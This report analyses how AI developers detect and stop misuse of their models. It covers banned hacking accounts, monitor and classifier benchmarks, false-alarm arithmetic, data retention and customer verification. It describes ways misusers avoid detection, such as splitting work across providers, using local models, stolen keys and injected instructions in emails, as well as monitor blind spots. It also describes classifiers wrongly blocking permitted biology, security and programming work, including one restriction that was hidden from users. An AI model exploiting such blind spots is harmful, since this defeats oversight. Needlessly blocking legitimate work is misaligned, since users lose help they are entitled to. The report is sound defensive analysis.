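Developers usually report on banned customers one campaign at a time. The main exception is the June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues, which compared GTG-1002 with other hackers who had misused Claude. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, enough to look for patterns that a single case can't show. It doesn't cover influence operations, scams or distillation.

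### From 832 accounts to 13,873 observations

Automated checks and staff investigations led Anthropic to the accounts. Anthropic banned other accounts that year, but the researchers used only accounts with enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of hacking methods.

For each account, the researchers summarized what the user had done, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are an attacker's goals at different stages, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

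The accounts averaged almost 17 observations each, and the median account used 16 different techniques. Because these figures are so close, the researchers probably counted each technique about once per account, however often the user requested it. If so, the data would not distinguish a person who requested a piece of malware once from a program that sent the same request a thousand times.

Most users wanted help with preparation. About 560 accounts, or 67 percent, used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to move laterally between systems inside a victim's network.

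The telecommunications company Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches. Anthropic supplied the analysis, so the report isn't an independent check on them.

### A risk score with three parts

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding up points under three headings.

| Part | Points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, intelligence about the user, attempts to avoid detection |
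| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to help with the harm; use of the API or a coding agent |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Claude graded users' technical skill from their prompts and tool use. The points for impact came from Anthropic's classifiers and its investigators' judgement.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, because they also wanted to identify people who had built working malware but not yet used it. An account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 60. The score ranks cases by how concerning they are and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a high-scoring user may not have harmed anyone.

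The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. The size of the increase also depends on the cut-off between low and medium risk, which they don't publish. Nearly half of the accounts over the year were above it, so it must be close to the median score, and a general rise of a few points could move many accounts from low to medium.

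They also conclude that the number of people misusing AI for hacking is growing, but they publish only percentages for the two halves of the year, not the number of accounts. Their best evidence of a real change, which doesn't depend on the score, is a shift in what people requested. Requests for help listing a system's user accounts, which usually mean the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9 percent, while requests for help developing tools fell by 12 percent. These shifts are modest, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16.

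### Chat window, API or coding agent

About 80 percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues also compared users who worked only in the chat window, only through the API or only with coding agents, and found their risk profiles "statistically indistinguishable". If that is right, a developer can infer little about how dangerous a hacker is from whether they used an agent or a chat window.

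The scoring complicates this finding because the vulnerability points depend partly on the interface. The API and coding agents get the most points because they can automate actions. Suppose a coding agent adds ten points and the chat window adds none. If a chat user and a Claude Code user both score 47, about the average in the study, all 47 of the chat user's points come from other factors, compared with 37 of the Claude Code user's. Equal totals would then mean that the chat users were more worrying on those other factors overall.

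The number of points for the interface isn't public and may be too small to matter. The researchers could check by ranking the 832 accounts without it. They did this for technical skill, and the ranking barely changed, but they report no such test for the interface.

The choice of accounts probably also favoured Claude Code. An agent's session records commands, files and results that researchers can match with the catalogue, while someone who asks two questions about malware in a chat window leaves much less to match. If accounts like that were dropped for lack of detail, the share using Claude Code would rise, and so would the average risk of the remaining chat users. The researchers could also have missed a moderate difference in risk, because only about 166 accounts had not used Claude Code, and these included both chat and API users.

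The interface is a poor measure of how much an attacker automated. The GTG-2002 extortionist used Claude Code but directed the whole operation. Many of the other Claude Code users probably treated it as a tool for writing code, as honest programmers do, since so few had Claude move through a victim's network.

ATT&CK also has no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack or picks its own targets, so none of the 13,873 observations could include this behavior. Guru and colleagues point out this gap, and Anthropic is discussing it with MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK. Guru and colleagues' view that the most dangerous attackers stand out by how they organize agents therefore depends mainly on GTG-1002, not on the 832 accounts.

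The study still gives good reason not to treat agent use alone as a warning sign, because it is normal among both banned hackers and honest programmers. Users' requests were more informative. Those who used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, since an attacker already inside a network is likely to get more points for impact.

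### How each campaign came to light

Guru and colleagues don't say how many of the 832 accounts were found through automated checks and how many through investigations. Developers disclose more about some individual campaigns. In the table, "Not stated" means the developer described the case without explaining what first exposed it.

| Campaign | Reported by | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
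| GTG-1002 espionage | Anthropic | Internal detection |
| Influence-for-hire service, 2025 | Anthropic | Internal detection |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | Internal detection |
| Russian state-media workers | Anthropic | Internal detection |
| Copying of Gemini's reasoning | Google | Internal detection |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic | Internal investigation |
| Iranian opposition group's shared agent | Anthropic | Internal investigation |
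| Iranian state propaganda offices | Anthropic | Internal investigation |
| Operation tied to UAE officials | Anthropic | Internal investigation |
| Rocket software in Yemen | Anthropic | Internal investigation |
| French agency's network | Anthropic | Internal investigation, with matching public articles |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Investigation of AI-generated social media posts |
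| Life-science platform | Anthropic | Blocked call |
| Kenyan political posts | Anthropic | Tip from OpenAI |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin" articles | OpenAI | Tip from Meta |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Anthropic | Tip from outside researchers |
| Telegram romance-scam bot | Anthropic | Tip from an outside researcher |
| PROMPTSPY malware | Google | Outside researchers found the malware |
| Agents that turned software fixes into attacks | Google | Server left exposed to the internet |
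| Dating-app network | Anthropic | Not stated |
| GTG-20006 espionage | Anthropic | Not stated |
| GTG-10007 espionage | Anthropic | Not stated |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Anthropic | Not stated |
| GTG-50020 attacks on AI companies | Anthropic | Not stated |
| GTG-50029 political hacking | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Orthopoxvirus reseller relay | Anthropic | Not stated |
| S2T surveillance platform | Anthropic | Not stated |
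| Alibaba distillation | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Moonshot distillation | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Indonesian dating scam | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Fake law firms | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Rybar content farm | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Comments defending an alleged cult leader | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | OpenAI | Not stated |

In its September report, Anthropic explains how it found each of the nine influence operations, but not how it found any of the hacking or surveillance cases. The hacking cases include some of the most autonomous agents, so the report omits how Anthropic found some of the campaigns that needed the least human involvement. Secrecy may be sensible, because hackers who knew what had exposed one group could avoid the same mistake.

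Most campaigns whose means of discovery is known were found internally, but Anthropic doesn't explain how its "internal detections" differ from its "internal investigations". Either term could cover a classifier that flagged a call, an employee who followed a link from a banned account, or a search of the logs for a known pattern. It is therefore impossible to count how often account-level detection caught campaigns that checks on single calls had missed.

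The life-science platform is the only case that was clearly discovered through a blocked call. The classifier had already stopped every exchange connected with that request, but Anthropic staff investigated further, partly because the application presented the work as civilian although a military institute was to carry it out.

Customers sometimes keep their access after a refusal. According to OpenAI, the user planning the campaign against Sanae Takaichi was refused in mid-October 2025 but returned with the status report at the end of the month. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately, it would not have had its evidence that the campaign had gone ahead, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it was already watching the account.

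Tips mostly led to campaigns in which people worked with the model directly, such as the Kenyan posts, the Godsin articles and the radio scripts. Even the Telegram bot produced each message only when a scammer requested it. Four tips are too few to establish a pattern, but one would be plausible. Outsiders can't see whether a person or a program is calling the model, so they notice public signs such as a fake author or an advertisement for a scam service. A pipeline that collects documents for a private portal produces few such signs.

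Public posts helped confirm cases more often than they started them, as with Rybar's comments. The Burke Institute case may be an exception, since OpenAI writes that the case "began as an investigation into AI-generated social media posts". This could mean that someone noticed the posts online or that the prompts stood out in ChatGPT's records.

### Missing denominators

A table of discovered campaigns can't show how many went undetected. A developer that bans 1,000 accounts for hacking in a year has caught 91 percent of them if 1,100 accounts were hacking, but 10 percent if 10,000 were, and its threat report could describe the same cases either way.

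None of the reports says how many calls the developer screened, how many the automated checks flagged, or how many flagged customers turned out to be innocent. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a long list of internal detections came from precise checks or from a large staff sorting through mostly false alarms. The developers could supply some of the figures from their own records.

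The reports also don't give the usual time between a customer's first misuse and the ban, though a few cases give some indication. Anthropic began investigating GTG-1002 within two weeks of its first confirmed attack, and GTG-50029 ran on stolen keys for a month. The French agency's sites were publishing by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic banned the agency no earlier than December, so it kept access for at least 11 more weeks. These cases can't be used to estimate an average, because Anthropic chose them for being notable.

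The mix of ways campaigns were found also depends partly on what each company can see. Because Google investigates break-ins and malware too, two of its cases in the table became public without any tip about a Gemini account. If victims and security companies wrote more of the reports, the same campaigns might appear to have been discovered through stolen data and infected computers.

### Campaigns spread over several models

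Using several companies' models can hide a campaign even from a developer that checks its own records well, because each company gets only part of the work. The user behind the Godsin articles wrote them with ChatGPT and asked it for image prompts to use with Gemini. OpenAI then saw the user return with a picture that Gemini had apparently made, and the picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. Google's records might have contained little more than requests for pictures. The dating-app studio also split its work among several companies' models.

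The Chinese "cyber special operations" went further, if the user's status reports were accurate. The reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One listed 300 operators in a single province. Another described trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which generate text, and YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images. These are open-weight models that the teams could run on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had run them, but it had earlier caught other users in China trying to use such models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

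OpenAI therefore had a record of a refused request for a plan and some documents about the results. The posts it found online did not appear to come from its models. If a local copy of Qwen or DeepSeek wrote them, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have no record of the requests either.

The status reports helped OpenAI connect the account to material elsewhere online. One mentioned an unusual hashtag describing Takaichi as a "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found a small number of uses of the hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside the kind of material the user had described. Another report referred to a website that OpenAI had already linked, in May 2024, to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation.

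This kind of evidence depends on people revealing too much to the model. In June 2026, OpenAI described another group with links to China that had ChatGPT edit its work reports, which revealed its security precautions. Anthropic reported that workers for three Iranian state propaganda institutions disguised their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and whom they worked for. A script that only requests 15 headlines and 3 stories reveals much less, although the person who runs it may still ask the model for help with other things.

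Some operators use a developer's model to build a system and a local model to run it. A consultant in Mali had Claude design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform uses local models to write reports on individuals, so Anthropic could end the design work but not the surveillance. A Chinese military researcher likewise connected air-defence targeting software to a model on an internal network.

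In a June 2025 blog post, *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security researcher Schneier (2025) predicted that developers would lose sight of people who misuse AI altogether, because they would be running models locally by the following year. That has happened only in part. Several of the 2026 cases involved local models, but spies and criminals still used stolen keys, false identities and reseller relays to reach Claude, presumably because they thought it was worth the risk. The cases can't show how many others switched entirely to local models, because those users never appear in a developer's records.

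### What developers gain from sharing

Sharing leads has clearly helped in a few cases, including the Kenyan one. Meta's lead on the Godsin articles let Meta remove the operation's Facebook pages and OpenAI ban its ChatGPT account.

The results are harder to judge when Anthropic passes information to other companies. It told other AI companies how the dating-app studio had used their models, and worked with them to disrupt that use. It doesn't report what those companies found in their own records or whether the studio lost access to all of their models. Anthropic also warned the other developers affected by the life-science platform, but the platform was soon running again.

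None of the developers publishes how many tips it sends or receives, or how many lead to a ban, so the successes they report could be typical or just the few worth mentioning.

Developers also can't share information about a campaign until someone recognizes it. The company whose model edited the dating apps' profile pictures may have seen only ordinary portraits, which would have given it no reason to warn anyone. Developers could compare account details before they suspect a particular customer, but that would mean giving competitors information about many honest customers. Such comparisons would also miss any model running on the operator's own computer.

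## Tests of automated misuse detection

Threat reports do not give error rates for automated checks, but developers and university researchers have measured them for some individual tools, mostly on test material they had already labeled harmful or harmless.

Developers divide misuse detection among several layers of software. A classifier scores each call while the model is answering and can block it. A monitor reads a whole session, including what an agent does with its tools. Other programs review an account's activity over time or group similar activity from different accounts. Human investigators mostly see what the software passes on to them.

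### Classifiers that can block a call

Anthropic presented its first classifiers of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One checked the user's request and another checked Claude's answer for content that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that reviews such systems, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of real requests and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

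A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a two-stage system that needs less computation. The first stage is a probe, a small formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while producing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic tried the system on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic.

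The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent overstates how much the new design improved accuracy. Anthropic's later version of the older design flagged only 0.073 percent of real traffic, so most of the drop must have other causes, such as a different threshold for raising a flag. The saving in computation is clearer. Cunningham and colleagues put it at more than 40-fold compared with an intermediate design, and their figures imply about 29-fold compared with the older one.

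People trying to defeat the new system spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. This is good evidence that the system resists people who want detailed answers about weapons. It doesn't show how many harmful requests the system missed in real traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful requests that traffic contained.

Hacking is harder to distinguish from legitimate work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compared probes with Gemini models instructed to act as classifiers. The harmless test material included questions that only sounded like attacks, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14 percent of these questions and 0.3 percent of ordinary programming requests. It also missed about 9 percent of attacks contained in a single short request and 14 percent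 of those that developed over several turns.

The researchers' preferred probe made fewer mistakes on harmless security questions than Flash, but it missed 26 percent of the attacks that developed over several turns. They got the best results by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to Flash, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes into Gemini.

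| Source | Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Easier chemistry questions | 1.5% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Hard chemistry questions | 26% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Real traffic | 0.05% |
| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary programming requests | 0.3% |
| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Harmless security requests | 14% |
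| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Harmless security conversations | 20% |
| Kramár and colleagues, preferred probe | Ordinary programming requests | 0.7% |
| Kramár and colleagues, preferred probe | Harmless security requests | 7% |
| Kramár and colleagues, preferred probe | Harmless security conversations | 11% |

A classifier with a low average error rate can therefore still have a high error rate for chemists or security professionals. Anthropic found that larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions, so part of the problem is small classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

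Developers also accept some false alarms by choice. When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their probes, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a security question less than half as heavily. Anthropic likewise describes a "safety margin" around Fable 5's hacking classifiers, which block some requests that are probably harmless to avoid missing dangerous ones.

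None of these tests covers influence operations or romance scams. Anthropic's hacking classifiers exclude fraud that does not involve malware, though separate classifiers cover some related subjects.

### Monitors that read a whole session

Session monitors are meant to catch harmful jobs whose individual steps look harmless. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 arrangements of such monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. In some transcripts, a user split a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. In others, the agent followed a malicious instruction hidden in an email or other text it had read.

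A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78 percent of the divided jobs, while one given the whole session up to that point caught 94 to 96 percent, depending on its instructions.

The monitors' instructions mattered much more for the hidden commands. Monitors that judged what the user and others had asked for did little better than chance, while one that judged the agent's actions caught nearly all of these cases. This supports recording what an agent does, since the requests alone may not reveal the harm.

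Pramod and colleagues got these results by letting each monitor wrongly flag up to 10 percent of the harmless transcripts. That rate may be acceptable for a company watching a few dozen of its own agents, but a developer with 10 million sessions a day would get about a million false alarms daily.

The monitors also often raised alarms at the wrong time. A useful alarm comes after the agent has begun to do something harmful but before it finishes the job. The best monitor did this in only half of the divided jobs, mainly because it and the others often reacted too early to preparation that did no direct harm. A developer that used these monitors to stop sessions would interrupt honest customers who prepare in the same way.

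With most of the underlying models, the monitors also flagged 28 to 48 percent of the sessions that ended with the agent refusing the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because there was nothing left to stop. But a refused request can be an excellent lead for an investigator. Anthropic, for example, found the life-science platform through a blocked grant application.

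One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so real sessions may be harder to judge. The test also didn't measure how well the monitors detect someone who is trying to evade them. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), included attackers who tried to stay hidden. Many existing defences were poor at detecting them, but tools that tracked a user's earlier requests showed promise.

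### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic began letting Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A request to click a button might come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which generates fake clicks on ads to collect money from advertisers. The difference may become clear only after hundreds of requests, and a long agent session can contain more text and screenshots than a reviewer could read in a day.

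By February 2025, Anthropic was already using Clio, a 2024 system that groups similar conversations from many users to show broad patterns. That month, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described a second system for checking individual users more closely. A model summarizes each exchange in a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text), recording what the user wanted and what happened. It then summarizes hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, rates the possible harm and cites the exchanges that support its conclusion.

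A staff reviewer reads the overall summary first. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer opens the exchanges it cites and a random sample of others. The random sample helps because the model might have cited the few suspicious exchanges in an otherwise ordinary account.

Anthropic staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not how many click farms the system caught. Sumers and colleagues call the overall summaries "highly reliable" but give no rate of misses or false alarms for them.

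Unlike a classifier, the model can report harms that its instructions don't mention. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on its list of harms. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam, probably because few people were using Claude to operate computers yet.

### 50,000 false alarms a day

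A hypothetical example shows why developers don't send every flagged call to a person. Suppose a developer receives 100 million calls a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99 percent of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the harmless ones, about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system flagged.

The classifier raises 99 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones each day, so only about one alarm in 500 is real. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take about 417 hours, a full working day for 52 people. Most alarms are false even though the classifier is accurate, because harmless calls outnumber malicious ones by a million to one. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to wrongly flag about 500 times fewer harmless calls.

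Now suppose that every account makes ten calls a day and that all the malicious calls come from ten accounts. The developer investigates an account only if the classifier flags at least three of its calls. There are 120 ways to choose three calls out of ten, so if the errors are independent, an innocent account's chance of reaching three flags is about

120 × 0.0005³ ≈ 0.000000015,

or 15 in a billion. With 10 million accounts, the developer would investigate an innocent customer about once a week, and would almost certainly catch all ten malicious accounts every day.

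Pooling can make even a poor classifier useful. If the classifier flagged only 30 percent of malicious calls, with the same false alarm rate, the developer would still find about six of the ten accounts on an average day.

### Where pooling fails

The errors in this example are independent, but the published tests suggest that real errors cluster. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million accounts belong to legitimate security testers, and the classifier wrongly flags 14 percent of their calls, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with harmless security requests. The average rate of wrong flags for all customers can still be 0.05 percent if the classifier makes slightly fewer mistakes on everyone else.

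Each tester now has about a 15 percent chance of reaching three flags in a day. The developer would investigate about 1,545 of them every day, along with the ten attackers, and within a month it would have investigated nearly every tester at least once. This is far fewer alarms than 50,000, but each would take longer to check, because a tester's account may be full of requests to break into systems, while a mistaken flag on a saucepan description is easy to dismiss. The real rate for testers is probably lower than 14 percent, because the test used questions chosen to resemble attacks and testers also ask about other things.

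Counting flags doesn't help detect misuse when malicious calls look no worse than harmless ones, as with the dating-app personas' messages. If the classifier flagged both equally often, a malicious account would have the same 15-in-a-billion chance of discovery as an innocent one, and the developer would catch one of the ten accounts about once every 18,000 years. A program that reads the calls together could still do better, because a pattern like the click farm's can be visible even when no single click looks suspicious.

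*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found, mathematically and in experiments, that pooling requests loses its value when a developer cannot link them to the same customer.

### The cost to privacy

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it isn't enough, because serious misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days when it released Fable 5 in June.

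Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the retention rule overrode earlier agreements not to keep data. Anthropic said it would not train on the data, would log any staff access, and would delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. The rule did not affect users of consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

Thirty days of records would cover roughly all of the month GTG-50029 spent using stolen keys, but less than half of the 11 weeks or more that the French agency kept its access. An investigator who discovered a campaign of that length at its end could not use the records to see how it began.

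False alarms make the loss of privacy worse. In the hypothetical example, if staff checked every flagged call, they would read about 50,000 innocent exchanges a day. Some might contain medical records or a company's unpublished accounts.

Many of Anthropic's business customers, especially in regulated industries, struggled to use a model under the new rule. Some handle material, such as confidential legal advice, that only certain people may see. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and planned to introduce it in stages from the autumn of 2026. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses recent traffic and sends any alerts to the customer, whose staff can review them without anyone at Anthropic reading the calls. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced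 a similar policy a month earlier.

This arrangement suits a company whose key has been stolen, because the alert goes to the owner, who has reason to act. It works less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the alert then goes to the people running the campaign. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organizations, which should reduce this risk. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the software can compare activity across customers when each holds its own data. If it can't, a campaign spread over several companies' accounts could go undetected.

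### The cost to honest pipelines

A person can rephrase a blocked request or complain, but an automated pipeline may have nobody watching it. If an online shop that sells garden chemicals ran a script overnight that sent 400 requests for product descriptions, and a classifier blocked five of them, those five product pages might stay blank until a customer asked about them.

Agents are more exposed to wrongful blocks because they make many calls. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 5 percent for a job of 100 calls and 39 percent for a job of 1,000. These figures assume independent errors, but an agent working on chemistry or security would probably be blocked more often, and one working on everyday topics less often. The damage also depends on whether the software repeats the blocked call, skips the step or abandons hours of work.

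When a request is flagged, Fable 5 often switches to another model instead of stopping. According to Forrester, Anthropic expected switches in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05 percent of requests, because a session can contain hundreds of requests and counts if even one is flagged. The pipeline can continue after a switch, but the second model may do weaker work for the pipeline's owner.

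The problem is worse if the owner doesn't know about it. Anthropic initially restricted some of Fable 5's help with AI development without showing users it was doing so. It estimated this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

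An example from biology suggests how many of a classifier's blocks can be unnecessary. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic released the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August, the company retrained the classifier, and in its tests the number of biology questions sent to a less capable model fell by about 85 percent. If the new classifier lets through nothing dangerous that the old one stopped, at least that share of the earlier blocks was unnecessary. The questions blocked unnecessarily included everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results.

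SC Media describes complaints about an earlier model, Opus 4.7, from people whose ordinary programming, structural biology or security teaching material had set off its safeguards. Users filed more than 30 such reports about Claude Code in April 2026. That is too few to estimate an error rate, since most people whose requests are blocked never file a report, but the reports involve the same subjects where the tests found clusters of errors.

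### Checking the customer instead of the text

A criminal and a tester hired by a company can send identically worded requests to break into the company's network. Anthropic concedes that they differ in who is doing the work and who has authorized it, which a classifier can't establish from the text. Developers have therefore begun to verify some customers and relax the safeguards for them.

As of October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals. Applicants may have to show a passport or other identity document and take a live selfie. Red Team Access is for organizations that carry out authorized attacks. It requires evidence such as professional certificates or a client's reference, and covers up to 75 people. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and covers up to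 25 people. Anthropic reviews applications for this level with the US government.

Anthropic still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference at every level. It also requires most participants to let it retain their data, and its staff review automated flags by default. Anthropic therefore still needs to monitor customers' calls, even though verification gives it more information about them.

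OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue level for defensive work and a Red level for approved organizations. Even after approval, customers must turn on the reduced safeguards themselves. OpenAI forbids participants to resell the access or use it in products for their own customers, which should make it harder to turn a verified account into a reseller relay. Individuals also need a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that they must pass a government ID check.

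In the hypothetical example, verification could remove most of the false alarms. If all 10,000 testers enrolled and the developer assessed them separately, it would investigate an innocent customer outside that group only about twice a month. It would still have to look for attackers among the testers, whose calls set off the classifier so often that three flags are weak evidence of an attack.

One such attacker is the ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have collected rewards for reporting security flaws to companies he was also extorting. People who report flaws for rewards can apply for Defense Access as individuals. An identity check would at least give investigators a name, and might deter an attacker who expects them to use it.

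Stolen access is easier to manage. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access permits only API keys that expire within seven days, and after that date it permits no API keys. The affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, which neither rule would have allowed. A thief could still take over a computer that is already logged in or, until the December change, steal a new key each week.

Verification takes longer than screening by a classifier and is open to fewer people. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but in October, Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. A capable tester without a registered company can get only the lowest level of access. Approved customers may still have permitted work blocked.

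Through these programmes, developers decide who gets more help than ordinary customers. The programmes are useful against hacking because a developer can withhold the most dangerous abilities from everyone else, and Anthropic has a similar one for life scientists for the same reason. They are less useful against fake newsrooms and romance scams, whose operators need only fluent, friendly text, which any ordinary account provides.
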